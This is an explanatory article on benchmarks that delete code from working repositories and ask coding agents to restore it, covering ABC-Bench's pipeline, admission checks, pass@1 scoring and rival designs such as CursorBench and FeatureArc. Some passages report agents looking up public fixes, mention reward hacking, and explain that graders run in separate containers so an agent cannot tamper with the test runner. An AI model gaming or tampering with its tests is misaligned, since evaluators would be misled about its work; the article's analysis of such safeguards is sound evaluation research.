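# Benchmarks that remove working code from real repositories and ask coding agents to restore it

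## What a masked-repository task is

A masked-repository task is a coding exercise for AI systems. Its designers take a working open-source program, delete the code behind one of its functions, and ask a system to write that code again. Automated tests then check whether the program works. Researchers collect these tasks into benchmarks, which are shared sets of problems for scoring and comparing systems. Companies that train language models also use this method. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how Reflection, an AI laboratory, removed features from working software to make practice problems for its own model.

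A *repository* is the folder that holds a software project's code, tests, settings and history of changes. Many of the projects in these benchmarks are web services, which run on a server and answer requests from other programs. An *endpoint* is one address and method through which such a service accepts a request. In an online shop, POST /api/orders might be the endpoint that creates an order. An *automated test* is a short program that runs part of the software and checks the result. A test of that endpoint could send an order for one book and check that the reply carries status code 201, the web's standard signal for "created". A *container* packages a program with the libraries and settings it needs, so that it runs the same way on any machine. Benchmark designers use containers to give every coding agent the same starting conditions.

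A *coding agent* is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands in a loop, using the result of each step to choose the next. The *scaffold* is the program that gives the model these tools and manages the loop. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) defines an agent as the model and scaffold together. A benchmark score depends on both. In the paper's results, the model Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of a set of programming tasks with one scaffold and 34.9% of the same tasks with another.

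### The recipe

Let R be the original, working repository. The designers choose a function, feature or endpoint and prepare a *mask* M, a change that deletes its implementation or replaces it with an empty placeholder. Applying M to R gives the *masked repository*, R−M. The designers also need an *instruction* I, which tells the agent what to build, and a set of tests T. The agent receives R−M and I, and works until it declares itself finished or reaches its step limit. The designers then use T to grade the resulting repository.

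*ABC-Bench* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 224 web-service tasks, illustrates the recipe with a small shop. The repository R creates orders and looks them up. The mask M removes the body of the function that stores new orders and inserts a placeholder that raises an error. The instruction I specifies two endpoints, one that creates an order and returns its identifier, and one that fetches the order. The test suite T has one test that checks that the service is running and another that orders a book and then fetches the order.

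Benchmarks differ in how they mask code and where I comes from. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the SusVibes benchmark, lets M only delete lines. *Commit0* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) empties the public functions of whole Python libraries. Commit0 uses the library's existing documentation as I, whereas in SusVibes a language-model agent reads the deleted code and writes a matching feature request. Writing the request after reading the code makes it easy to ask for exactly what T will check, but also easy to reveal too much of the solution.

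### The two admission checks

Before adding a task to the benchmark, its designers run T, with no agent involved, to confirm that T passes on R and fails on R−M.

The first check rules out tasks that nobody could solve. If T fails on working software, either the tests contain a mistake or the container does not run the program properly, and even a perfect answer would fail. The second check rules out tasks that need no work. If T passes on R−M, either the mask missed the relevant code or the tests never run it, and an agent that did nothing would get full marks. T fails if at least one of its tests fails. In the shop example, the service still starts after masking, so the test that checks whether it is running passes, but the test that places an order fails.

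Some designers add further checks. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FeatureBench*, a benchmark of 200 larger features, require that tests of the program's other features still pass on R−M, to check that the mask removed only the target. They then restore the removed code and require every test to pass again. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes the same sequence, plus three independent trial runs for each task. The repeated runs filter out tests whose results vary between runs for reasons such as timing, since these would make agents' scores depend on luck.

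All of these checks examine how T behaves on the original program and on the program with a hole in it. An agent will submit a third program, and neither admission check establishes whether T will grade that one correctly. In the shop example, the test orders one book, fetches the order, and checks that the item is a book, but it never checks the quantity, so a service that failed to record the quantity would pass. Real test sets are usually longer than this simplified example, but they have the same limit. Passing the two admission checks shows only that T can distinguish a working feature from an absent one, so T may still accept a faulty one.

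### What "ground truth" means here

In machine learning, *ground truth* usually means the correct answers that a grader compares with a system's output. In a masked-repository task, the removed code is a correct answer, which researchers call the *reference solution* or *gold patch*, but the grader does not compare the agent's code with it. ByteDance's *AInsteinBench* (2025), a benchmark of scientific software in which some tasks follow the masking recipe, explains that a function can have many implementations, so the original code is "only a reference answer but not a good verification".

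The reference solution proves that the task has at least one solution, and the designers use it to try out T before the agent starts. It plays no part in the grade. An agent can store the data differently, divide the work among other functions or use another algorithm and still earn full credit if its code passes T. An agent that reproduces nearly all of the removed code but reverses one condition may earn nothing.

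How much freedom the agent has in practice depends on which parts of the program the tests use. A test that sends requests to an endpoint checks only the replies, so the agent can implement everything behind the endpoint in any way that produces the right ones. A test that calls an internal function fixes that function's name, location and inputs, so the instruction I must include them or the agent has to guess. FeatureBench spells out the required interface in every instruction. Reflection instead designed the hidden tests for its training tasks to accept alternative implementations.

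### Removed code and changes from history

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the best-known benchmark for coding agents, builds its tasks from past code changes instead of removing working code. The team started with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories. A pull request is a proposed change to a project, which the maintainers review and may merge. The team kept merged pull requests that resolved a reported problem, changed the project's tests, and made at least one failing test pass. That left 2,294 tasks. In each task, the agent gets the repository as it stood just before the change and the text of the original report. The developers' own change is the reference solution.

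The missing code in such a *history-derived task* is a change that developers later made, whereas in a masked-repository task it is code that the benchmark's designers removed. The two may be hard for the agent to tell apart, since both involve a repository with missing code and a request to supply it, but the difference has several consequences.

A history-derived task starts from a repository state that developers actually worked in, whereas R−M may never have existed before the benchmark's designers created it. The remaining code was developed alongside the missing part, and may still call it, import it or store data in the form it expected. These traces can help an agent that knows how to interpret them.

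Masked-repository tasks also differ from history-derived ones in who writes the request. Developers and users wrote the SWE-bench reports without expecting them to be used to test someone else's solution. Jimenez and colleagues therefore had to discard tasks whose tests call functions first introduced in the developers' solution, because the reports rarely name those functions and a solver couldn't be expected to guess the names. Designers who write the request with the removed code in front of them can supply the names and keep tasks that the history-derived method would discard.

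Masking also gives benchmark designers more choice over what the agent must build, because they can remove any part of the code whose absence the tests can detect. Zhou and colleagues argue that a feature often grows over several pull requests scattered across a project's history, so a method that takes one pull request at a time is limited to the pieces developers happened to submit. By their count, feature requests make up only about 18–22% of SWE-bench.

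*Change2Task* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents score differently on historical tasks and on tasks made by removing code from a recent version of the same repository. The second kind was built by undoing merged pull requests on the recent version, so each mask corresponded to a historical change. Because the surrounding code had often changed since the merge, the restored code had to bring back the behaviour but did not have to match the original text. The target tests had to pass on the healthy version, fail on the masked one and pass again on the restored one. Four agents attempted both tasks in each of 900 pairs, and they solved 41.1% of each set. In 89.7% of cases an agent solved both tasks in a pair or failed both. In the rest, the agent solved only the historical task 186 times and only the rebuilt task 186 times.

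That is good evidence that cutting a change out of current code does not by itself make a task easier or harder. It is weaker evidence about masks in general, because more than half of the pairs were bug fixes and every mask was modeled on a single change that developers had once made. The emptied libraries in Commit0 don't correspond to any such change.

### How the scores work

Most later benchmarks use SWE-bench's terms for two kinds of test. A *fail-to-pass test* passes on R, fails on R−M, which is the repository the agent receives, and must pass once the agent has finished. A *pass-to-pass test* covers other behaviour. It passes before the agent starts and must still pass afterwards, so it catches an agent that breaks something else to build the feature. The median SWE-bench task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

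An agent *resolves* a task when every required test passes, and the *resolved rate* is the share of tasks it resolves. Because there is no partial credit, the resolved rate can be much lower than the share of tests passed. On FeatureBench, Claude Opus 4.5 with the OpenHands scaffold passed 45.5% of the fail-to-pass tests in an average task but resolved only 10.5% of the tasks. The share of tests passed measures progress, while the resolved rate measures how often a user would have received a feature that passed every required test. Commit0 reports the share of individual tests that pass, so its percentages are not comparable to the resolved rates of other benchmarks.

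Agents also vary from one attempt to the next, because the model draws on chance when it generates text and small early differences grow as the work proceeds. The usual measure is *pass@1*, the probability that an agent resolves a task in a single attempt. Suppose that a benchmark has N tasks, that the agent attempts each of them m times, and that it succeeds cᵢ times on task i. Then

pass@1 = (c₁/m + c₂/m + … + c_N/m) / N

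A task that the agent resolves in two of three runs adds two thirds of a point to the sum. The result equals the average of the m separate resolved rates, so pass@1 over several runs is a resolved rate that is less affected by luck. Yang and colleagues run each ABC-Bench task three times.

Many published scores rest on one run. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of their agent configurations ten times on a human-checked subset of SWE-bench, and each configuration's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. A lead of two or three points between single runs therefore means very little. One agent with a pass@1 of 34.4% could resolve 52.9% of the tasks at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% in all five. The 15.5% figure is arguably the most relevant one for software that nobody intends to check.

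### The question in dispute

People disagree about what a high score would mean. Does restoring removed code measure the ability to build software unaided?

A masked-repository task arguably tests real-world development, at least in part. The agent works in a real project that other people wrote. Between reading I and the final run of T, it has no one to ask, and it has to find where the missing part belongs, fit its code to the code around it and make the whole project run. Yang and colleagues present ABC-Bench as a test of "real-world" development on these grounds.

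Masked-repository tasks may leave out much of the work of building software, because someone else has already decided what the program should do, divided it into parts and left all but one of the parts in place. *Zero2Repo* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) instead starts agents in an empty workspace with a description of the product and requires them to deliver the whole repository. Tests also limit what a benchmark can measure. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), a benchmark of successive requests to one repository, lists among its limitations that it measures "fixed-test correctness, not user intent, readability or production readiness", and the same is true of any masked-repository benchmark that grades by tests alone.

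Software rarely needs only one change. In *FeatureArc* (2026), ten coding agents extended features over two to ten stages, building on their own earlier code. They succeeded 62.7% of the time at the first stage, but only 28.5% when the tests covered the whole feature at the end. In a typical masked-repository task, the agent does one piece of work on code that someone else left in good order, which is closer to FeatureArc's first stage than to the full sequence.

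## The designers' case: how ABC-Bench turns working endpoints into tasks

Besides a request, a programming task for an agent needs a project that runs on a fresh machine, a solution, and tests that correct answers will pass. Designers who mask repositories argue that working software is the best place to start because it already runs and contains a solution. They can also run every test on it before any agent sees the task.

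### What working software saves

Designers who build a task from a project's history have to get an old version running, with libraries that may since have changed or disappeared. Qi and colleagues call this work costly and brittle. They cite daVinci-Env, a project that reported spending about $891,000 on 45,320 environments, or roughly $20 each.

Cutting code out of the current version avoids much of this expense, because every task made from that version can share one working environment. In Change2Task, Qi and colleagues undid old pull requests on current code, and sharing environments reduced set-up time by 58% and storage by 71%. Total spending fell by only 11%, probably because a language-model agent had to reconstruct the earlier state of the code for 615 of the 900 tasks. Designers may therefore spend much of what they save on environments on running models.

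Masking also needs little human labour. For FeatureBench, Zhou and colleagues wrote the installation commands for 24 repositories by hand. This took about three minutes per repository and, by their estimate, under an hour in total. An automated pipeline did the rest, from choosing the tests to removing the code and writing the request. It produced 3,825 runnable environments, from which they selected 200 tasks.

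To test whether automation had made the instructions worse, the designers had a senior engineer revise them for 30 tasks. Gemini 3 Pro resolved 10% of the tasks with either version. GPT-5.1-Codex went from 16.7% to 20%, a difference of one task. Thirty tasks are too few to rule out a modest problem, but badly worded instructions do not seem to explain most of the failures.

### Tasks that nobody committed

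Masking also lets designers create tasks that don't follow a project's commit history, the ordered record of its code changes. Suppose developers added discount codes to an online shop over six months, using one pull request for the database table, another for the endpoint, a third to correct the rounding and a fourth to add expiry dates. If a benchmark makes each task from one pull request, an agent might have to correct the rounding or add expiry dates, but no task would require it to build the whole discount code feature.

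Designers could in principle join the four pull requests together. Zhou and colleagues argue that this is hard to do reliably because many pull requests aren't labeled as part of a feature. Unrelated changes may also have been made to the same files in between. Even a perfect reconstruction would only give the combinations of changes that developers actually made.

The current version of the shop already contains all four changes as one finished feature. The designers can remove it without knowing who wrote which part, or when, but they do need to know which code belongs to it. FeatureBench identifies that code by recording which functions run during the feature's tests.

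The resulting tasks are larger. FeatureBench's reference solutions for work inside an existing repository average 790 lines across about 16 files, compared with 33 lines across fewer than two files in SWE-bench. Some of that gap comes from selection, since Zhou and colleagues kept only tasks with more than 100 lines to write. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about the size of a typical feature, but it shows that masking can produce tasks of a size that is rare among single pull requests. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection's engineers similarly removed features to extend their training tasks to larger changes that span several files and subsystems. They used these tasks to complement ones mined from project history.

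Change2Task indirectly supports the argument by showing how much work it takes to carry a historical change into current code. When Qi and colleagues only reversed the original patch, they got a valid task for 81 of 621 bug fixes. Their full procedure, in which an agent rewrote code where necessary, succeeded for 500. A designer who masks a feature directly doesn't have to find where an old change ended up in the current code.

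### Why endpoints

ABC-Bench applies the method to *backends*, the parts of web services that run on a server and handle requests. When Yang and colleagues introduced it on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data, one of them complained that existing benchmarks often stop at "generating correct code snippets". A backend developer also has to navigate an unfamiliar repository, set up its environment and get a live service running. ABC-Bench was meant to cover all of this work.

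Endpoints suit this aim because another program can test them from outside. If the original service responds correctly, the designers have a working example of the entire job, including deployment.

### From 2,000 repositories to 224 tasks

Yang and colleagues made the tasks with a *construction agent*, which was GPT-5 with the ability to run commands. They started with 2,000 repositories under the MIT licence, which lets others copy and modify the code, and filtered them for good backend projects.

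The construction agent searches each remaining project for groups of related endpoints by reading the code that connects web addresses to functions and any machine-readable documentation of the interface. It then writes new tests for each group, some to check that the service is reachable and others to check that the endpoints work correctly. Yang and colleagues chose not to rely on the projects' own tests because those may be incomplete or out of date. Writing new tests also lets them check every project in the same way, through web requests. However, no developer has depended on these tests, so any mistakes in them have had less chance to be noticed.

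Next, the construction agent works out which libraries the project needs and writes a *Dockerfile*, a text file of instructions for building a container. It then builds the container, starts the service inside it and confirms that the service is listening for requests on the expected port.

It creates the task only after that. It writes an instruction that describes the missing behaviour, identifies the code that provides it, and prepares a mask that removes that code.

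Each candidate must then pass the two admission checks. Yang and colleagues deploy the service afresh for each check, in its original form for one and with the mask applied for the other.

FeatureBench's designers and Reflection also check that the rest of the program still works after the code is removed. Yang and colleagues describe no such check for ABC-Bench, and a finished task tests only the chosen group of endpoints. A task could therefore be accepted even if removing the code damaged an endpoint outside that group, and an agent could receive full marks even if it broke one while restoring the missing code.

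Human review is the last step. In the version of the paper published in July 2026, Yang and colleagues write that human experts reviewed the task descriptions and code changes, looking for realistic work, such as login procedures and database transactions, and rejecting trivial edits. The appendix describes a more modest review, in which the authors checked the titles and descriptions without outside annotators. Neither account mentions anyone reading the generated tests.

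The pipeline produced 600 candidate tasks, which Yang and colleagues cut to 224 to balance the programming languages and *frameworks*, the ready-made code on which developers build web services. The 376 removed tasks therefore do not show how often the pipeline fails. The paper does not report how many tasks failed either admission check or how many the reviewers rejected, and those numbers would better show how reliable the automation is.

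The final tasks come from 127 repositories and cover 8 languages and 19 frameworks. C# has the most tasks, with 43, followed by JavaScript (38), Java (34), PHP (33), Ruby (33), Go (29), Python (10) and Rust (4). Python's share, less than 5%, is unusually small, given that SWE-bench, Commit0 and FeatureBench consist entirely of Python projects. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the balance is imperfect because they could not find enough suitable repositories for some of the less common languages and frameworks.

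Some tasks come from rubygems.org and Packagist, which distribute packages to Ruby and PHP developers. Others come from teaching material, including a repository called Spring-MVC-Tutorials. All of it is real code in that people wrote and published it, but restoring an endpoint in a tutorial is a different job from restoring one in a service that thousands of developers depend on.

Yang and colleagues list the amount of computing the pipeline needs among their limitations, particularly when it has to process thousands of repositories. They also tested GPT-5 on the finished benchmark, although it had worded the task instructions, and a model might follow its own wording more easily. If GPT-5 had this advantage, it still scored lower than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

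### The orders task, step by step

Yang and colleagues illustrate the whole process with the small shop from the previous section, a Python service built with the FastAPI framework. The construction agent groups the shop's two endpoints, POST /api/orders for creating orders and GET /api/orders/{id} for fetching them.

It writes a test file for each kind of check. The connectivity test, in `test_connect.py`, requests /health and checks for status code 200, which signals success. The functional test, in `test_func.py`, orders a book and then fetches the order. It checks for status 201 on the first request and 200 on the second.

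The environment is equally small. The `requirements.txt` file lists four Python packages, and a five-line Dockerfile copies the project into a container, installs the packages and starts the server.

Two short functions implement the endpoints' logic. `create_order` inserts the customer's data into a database table, receives the new row's identifier, and returns it with the data. `get_order` looks up a row by its identifier. The construction agent treats these functions as the reference solution.

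The placeholder for the two-line body of `create_order` is a "TODO" comment and a statement that raises Python's `NotImplementedError`, which programmers use to mark unfinished code. The function keeps its name and single parameter, so the rest of the program can still call it.

The masked service can still start because Python does not run a function's body until something calls the function. The error occurs only when the functional test sends its order, and the test stops there, before fetching anything.

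In the example, the instruction tells the agent to implement both endpoints, and Yang and colleagues present both functions as the reference solution, but the printed mask removes only `create_order`. The agent can still read `get_order`, which shows that the service keeps its orders in a table called "orders". This reveals much of the missing code, which has to put new orders in the same table. The example is only an illustration, so it would be unfair to judge the benchmark's difficulty by it.

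A fuller instruction in the same paper gives a better idea of the real tasks. The mask has removed the logic for readers' comments from a Java service for publishing articles. The agent has to restore four methods, which together support three endpoints for adding, listing and deleting comments. The instruction names the file to edit and the existing database functions to use. It also specifies that only a comment's author may delete it, and which kind of error each method should raise.

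This instruction leaves the agent few design decisions, but the agent still has to understand how comments, articles and users are related in an unfamiliar codebase. It also has to write a Dockerfile, because this is one of the 92 tasks in which the designers withhold the environment files as well.

### What the agent receives

The finished package for the orders task contains the masked repository, the instruction, the Dockerfile and the two test files, but not the original body of `create_order`. The agent sees the following:

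| Part of the task | In the orders example | Available to the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Surrounding code | The rest of the service, including `get_order` | Yes |
| Masked function | `create_order` | Name, parameter and placeholder only |
| Instruction | The two endpoints and the replies they should give | Yes |
| Environment files | The Dockerfile | Yes in 132 tasks of the benchmark, no in the other 92 |
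| Grading tests | `test_connect.py` and `test_func.py` | Unclear |

For the 92 environment tasks, Yang and colleagues delete the set-up files that the construction agent generated and extend the instruction to ask for a new Dockerfile. The project's own list of libraries may remain. In the paper's overview of a typical task, the agent being tested reads an existing `requirements.txt` before it drafts the Dockerfile.

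The agent also gets a sample Dockerfile. The one attached to the Java comment task is for a Python project, so the agent can follow its structure but has to replace nearly all of its contents. Such samples still seem to help. When Yang and colleagues removed them and the accompanying notes, all four models in the experiment scored lower overall.

### Grading in a second container

The agent works in an outer container, where it can read and edit the repository, install software and change the Docker configuration. By default it has 100 turns, each consisting of one action and its result. When the agent submits its work or runs out of turns, the grading system tries to build a separate, inner container from the current code and configuration. It then starts the service there, sends it real web requests and bases the result only on the replies.

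The second container makes the test considerably stricter. Suppose the agent discovers that the shop needs another database library and installs it by hand in the outer container. The service now works, and the agent submits. If the agent forgot to add the library to `requirements.txt` or the Dockerfile, the inner container will not have it. The service may then crash on startup and fail the health check, and the agent gets no credit for an otherwise correct `create_order`. Developers know this problem well from software that runs only on its author's computer. Most benchmarks cannot detect it because they supply a prepared environment.

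Yang and colleagues consider this the right standard because a service that won't start is useless. But a failure on one of the 92 environment tasks can have two causes, so they also report how often the service started and how often it passed the functional tests once started.

ABC-Bench can cover eight languages because it grades through web requests. Its tests are short Python programs, which can send requests to a service written in Rust or PHP as easily as to one written in Python. FeatureBench, by contrast, uses Python's own tools to run tests and trace functions, which ties its pipeline to Python repositories.

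The same arrangement prevents the benchmark from enforcing some parts of an instruction. In the comment task, the agent must use a particular existing method to check whether a user wrote a comment. An agent that compared the users' identifiers directly could produce the same replies, and the grader couldn't detect the difference. This limitation is reasonable for a benchmark of working services, though a maintainer reviewing the code might well object to the direct comparison.

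Separate containers also make it harder to cheat. If the program that runs the tests were in the agent's workspace, an agent with full control of that workspace could tamper with it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes the same precaution in Reflection's training. Engineers applied each submitted change in a fresh environment, so that an agent could not carry alterations from its own machine into the grader.

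### Whether agents can see the grading tests

The published descriptions of ABC-Bench do not make clear whether an agent can read or run the grading tests while it works. The orders example suggests that it can. Its instruction ends with a request to run "the provided tests", the two test files sit next to the repository in the finished package, and `requirements.txt` includes pytest, a common program for running Python tests.

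The instruction for the comment task, which Yang and colleagues present as one they used in the benchmark, suggests otherwise because it doesn't mention tests. Neither do the two templates from which they derive their instructions. The January 2026 version of the paper has the same comment instruction, but it lacks the orders example and doesn't mention provided tests. The phrase may therefore be an imprecise detail in an illustration that Yang and colleagues added later.

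The tests were probably hidden from the agents, and the software used for the evaluation is further evidence of this. Yang and colleagues ran their experiments through Terminal-Bench, a framework that runs agents in containers and manages their tasks. Its guide for task writers, *Tasks*, tells them to keep test files out of the container image. The framework copies the tests into the agent's container only after the agent has finished, so an agent working on a task built this way never sees them. But ABC-Bench's package does not follow the guide's folder layout, and its service runs in a second container that the guide does not require, so it may also handle tests differently.

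The answer affects how to interpret the scores, including the benchmark's best published result of 63.2%. Zhou and colleagues measured the effect of visible tests on 30 FeatureBench tasks. With the tests hidden, Gemini 3 Pro resolved 10% of the tasks and GPT-5.1-Codex resolved 20%. With the tests visible, they resolved 60% and 63.3%. An agent that has the tests can run them, read the error messages and revise its code until everything passes. It can also discover details that the instruction leaves out.

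The effect in ABC-Bench could be smaller. The orders instruction already specifies the addresses and status codes that the tests check, whereas an average FeatureBench task has more than 60 checks. Seeing the tests could help more in the comment task. If a requested comment does not exist, the service must raise an error with the exact message that another part of the program relies on, and the instruction does not give that message. An agent without the tests has to find the wording in the repository. If the tests check the message, an agent that can see them can copy it.

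## The rival views: private code, real project history, new tasks and maintainers' judgement

ABC-Bench and similar benchmarks remove one piece of public code, leave the rest in place and grade the replacement with tests. Other benchmarks depart from one or more of these choices. Some use private code or follow a feature through its history, while others use newly written tasks or grade by the standards of a project's maintainers.

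### Private code: CursorBench

Cursor sells a code editor with a built-in coding agent. Customers can run the agent on models from several companies or on Cursor's own model, Composer. Cursor compares these models on CursorBench, a set of tasks drawn from real sessions with the agent.

The case for private code starts from leakage, which happens when an agent can find the answer while it works. A fix to a public project is usually on the internet, and an audit by Cursor found that agents often looked it up. Designers can prevent this by cutting off the internet and deleting the repository's history. But developers normally let their agents search the web and read old commits, so an agent without these tools is doing a somewhat different job. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a post on Cursor's website, Jain gives this difference as one reason to prefer private repositories.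 The agent can keep its usual tools because the answer isn't on the web, though designers still have to hide any later commits in the repository.

Cursor finds its tasks with Cursor Blame, a tool that traces committed code back to the request that led an agent to write it. According to *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026), the requests come from Cursor's own engineers. Each task therefore pairs a developer's real request with the code the developer committed.

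These requests can be very short. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* describes one that is just the word "fix" and a stack trace, the list of function calls that a program prints when it crashes. By contrast, ABC-Bench's instruction for restoring readers' comments names the file to edit and the database functions to use. Cursor's team built its benchmark because public scores no longer matched developers' reactions to new models, and vague requests are one plausible reason. CursorBench 3.1 also has tasks in planning, code review and understanding a codebase. Masking can't easily produce such tasks, because they have no missing code to restore.

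The first drawback is that nobody outside Cursor can inspect the tasks to check whether "fix" has one reasonable interpretation in that repository, or whether the grader would accept a different repair. Outsiders also can't tell why scores change between versions. At its highest setting, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 72.9% on version 3.1 and, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 tops CursorBench at $2.81 per task, far below rivals* (2026), 70.5% on version 3.2. By mid-November, LLMReference's *CursorBench* (2026) listed 60.4% as the best score on version 4.0. The newer tasks may be harder, or the grading may be stricter.

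Cursor also has a commercial interest in the results. On version 3.1, its Composer 2.5 model scored 63.2% at an average cost of $0.55 per task, while Claude Opus 4.7 at its highest setting scored 64.8% at $11.02. This comparison helps Cursor promote Composer, but it isn't evidence of bias. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 also came close behind the leaders on an independent index of coding agents.

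Cursor also uses CursorBench to decide how to improve its own products. If engineers repeatedly keep the changes that raise the score, Composer may come to suit these tasks better than other work, without anyone intending it.

Other companies can supply private code without this conflict. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) uses production code licensed from businesses, with tasks about matters such as billing and tax. Claude Fable 5.1 came first, resolving 38.8%. The benchmark has only ten tasks, which suggests suitable private code is hard to obtain.

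Defenders of masking can accept much of this argument, because a company could mask code in its own private repositories. It would then have secret tasks and a reference solution it could run before testing any agent. Private masking would also avoid a likely bias in CursorBench, whose tasks begin with code that an agent helped to write and an engineer accepted. CursorBench probably leaves out work that agents couldn't do even with an engineer's help, whereas a designer can mask code regardless of who wrote it.

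Public tasks also let critics find mistakes. Anyone can see that the mask in ABC-Bench's orders example leaves a useful clue, whereas a similar flaw in CursorBench could go unnoticed outside the company.

### Real project history: FeatureArc

A masked-repository task ends when the agent submits its code, so the agent never has to build on its own design. Researchers at Tencent and the Chinese University of Hong Kong built *FeatureArc* to test agents that keep extending a feature they wrote.

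They distinguish four levels of delegation by what the user tells the agent after a failed stage. At the first level, the user explains how to fix the problem. At the second, the user points out what went wrong, and at the third, says only that the stage failed. At the fourth, the user gives the next request without mentioning the failure, and the agent has to discover its earlier mistakes itself. Tencent's existing evaluations covered the first three levels, and the team wanted tasks for the fourth.

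The team first tried splitting a single feature request into stages, but the stages depended only weakly on each other. They "behaved largely as independent single-stage tasks", so they revealed little about how agents extend their own code. For example, a request for discount codes might be split into one stage for percentage discounts and another for free delivery. An agent could get the percentages wrong and still add free delivery correctly, because neither part uses the other.

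Project history offers stages that depend on one another, because developers built each extension on existing code. In one FeatureArc task, the first stage adds a function, `app.run()`, that starts a job and returns its identifier. The second adds `app.runAndWait()`, which calls `app.run()` and waits for the job to finish. The third lets jobs accept files. If an agent makes a mistake in `app.run()`, that mistake carries over into the second stage.

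To build a task, the team's software searches a repository's history for commits that extend the same feature, using shared files and calls between functions as evidence. A language model reviews each proposed sequence and discards unrelated changes. The software creates the starting state by removing the whole feature from the final version of the code, then restores the feature one stage at a time. The tests for a stage must fail before that stage's code is restored and pass afterwards. Another model writes the specification for each stage from the restored code and its tests.

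The benchmark has 73 features, divided into 263 stages, from 53 repositories in Python, Go, TypeScript and Rust. The median stage changes 426 lines of source code. An agent works through each feature in one continuous session and sees only the specifications for the current and earlier stages. The graders test each stage in secret, without reporting failures to the agent or replacing its faulty code, and test the complete feature at the end.

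The best agent, built on Claude Opus 5.5, passed 83.6% of first stages but completed only 49.3% of features. Agents completed two-stage features in 44.4% of runs, but features with five or more stages in only 1.5%.

Uncorrected mistakes explain much of the decline. After passing one stage, agents passed the next stage's tests of new behaviour 70.2% of the time, compared with 22.6% after failing one. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error. The agents' own tests did little to reveal mistakes. When those tests passed at the end of a stage, the code passed the hidden tests of new behaviour 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.4% for all stages.

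This design has drawbacks. Running long sessions for every agent is expensive, so the team limited the evaluation set. The method also requires a project history from which software can separate the changes that built one feature from developers' other changes. After the first stage, each agent continues from its own code, so no two agents face quite the same task, and a low score at stage three may reflect a poor decision at stage one.

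Defenders of masking can point out that FeatureArc also starts from a masked repository. Its team used project history to decide what to remove and in what order to request it, but created the starting code by removing a feature from working software. Masking and project history are therefore easy to combine.

The results also suggest that a single task measures much of what a multi-stage feature does. When agents had passed every earlier stage, they passed the next one 70.1% of the time, with no downward trend as the feature grew. They passed 62.7% of first stages, so at these rates they would complete about 31% of three-stage features (0.627 × 0.701 × 0.701). This is close to the observed 28.5% for features that averaged 3.6 stages. Agents also ranked in a similar order on first stages and whole features, with a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 would mean an identical order.

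But a single task can't show whether an agent would later notice and repair its own mistakes. If agents became good at this, their success on long features could rise well above what this multiplication predicts, while their scores on single tasks stayed the same.

### New tasks: BackendForge and RepoGenesis

Masking and FeatureArc both start with a project that someone else has designed. In *BACKENDFORGE*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) classify ABC-Bench as work inside an existing repository and give agents the larger task of building a complete web service. The agent receives a written specification and an OpenAPI contract, a machine-readable file that lists a service's endpoints, their inputs and their replies. The agent must produce a Python service that runs in a container. As in ABC-Bench, the graders send web requests and judge only the replies.

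The 56 tasks derive from real open-source applications, but Guo and colleagues rewrote each application's endpoints, login system and rules. An agent that copied the original code would therefore fail. This also means that the original can't serve as the reference solution. Instead, the specification and contract define what is correct, and language-model agents build the tests and a reference service from them:

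1. A test-writing agent drafts tests from the two documents. A reviewing agent rejects any test that the documents don't support. This left 7,250 tests across the benchmark.
2. Once those tests are fixed, a coding agent writes the reference service and repairs it until it passes them.
3. The test-writing agent then looks for new tests that the reference service fails. For each one, the reviewing agent decides whether the documents really require the behaviour.
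4. If they do, the coding agent repairs the service until it passes the new test and all the earlier ones. The new test then joins the benchmark.

The review is meant to exclude tests with hidden requirements. Suppose an agent's service receives a request to delete an item that doesn't exist. Some services return status code 404 ("not found"), while others return 204 (success) because the item is absent either way. If the documents don't specify a response, a test that accepts only 404 would fail a reasonable service, so the reviewing agent should reject the test.

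BackendForge's first tests are written before the reference service, when there is no code to read. This also avoids a risk in ABC-Bench, where the agent that writes the tests has already read the original code and could mistake an incidental detail for a requirement.

The 640 additional tests make up only about 8% of the final 7,890, but adding them lowered GPT-5.5's success rate from 55.4% to 28.6%. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 58.9% to 17.9% and lost first place. A service has to pass every test to succeed, so a few gaps in a test set can change both the scores and the ranking.

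Some of this fall comes from how the designers chose the tests. They included a test only if a service written by a language model had failed it, and other models probably tend to make the same mistakes. The failures are still real defects if the reviewing agent read the documents correctly.

That proviso is the method's main weakness. Language models wrote the tests, reviewed them and built the reference service. If they misread a sentence in the same way at all three steps, the reference service will pass a faulty test and nothing will reveal the error. The reference service shows that one program can pass all the tests, but no user has ever depended on it.

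*RepoGenesis* (Peng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) also requires the agent to build a whole service. The agent starts from a README that lists the service's endpoints and rules. The evaluation set has 30 services in Python and Java, six taken from GitHub and 24 based on requirements that researchers wrote for the benchmark.

Peng and colleagues rely on review to establish that the tests are correct. Gemini 3 Pro drafted the tests, and three other models scored them on a ten-point scale without seeing one another's scores. A human researcher intervened when two scores differed by more than three points. If the models agreed that a test was poor, another model revised it, for up to five rounds.

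At first the reviewers agreed barely more than chance would predict, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.032 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). Alpha rose to a respectable 0.69 after the researchers clarified the scoring guide. But reviewers who agree can still overlook a contradiction between two tests. Running the tests on a working service would expose the contradiction, so BackendForge offers stronger evidence that its tasks are solvable.

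The best system scored 23.67% for functional correctness on the Python services and 21.45% on the Java ones. Getting a service to start was much easier, and at least one system managed it every time. Half of the 277 classified failures came from inconsistencies between files, such as two parts of a program expecting data in different forms.

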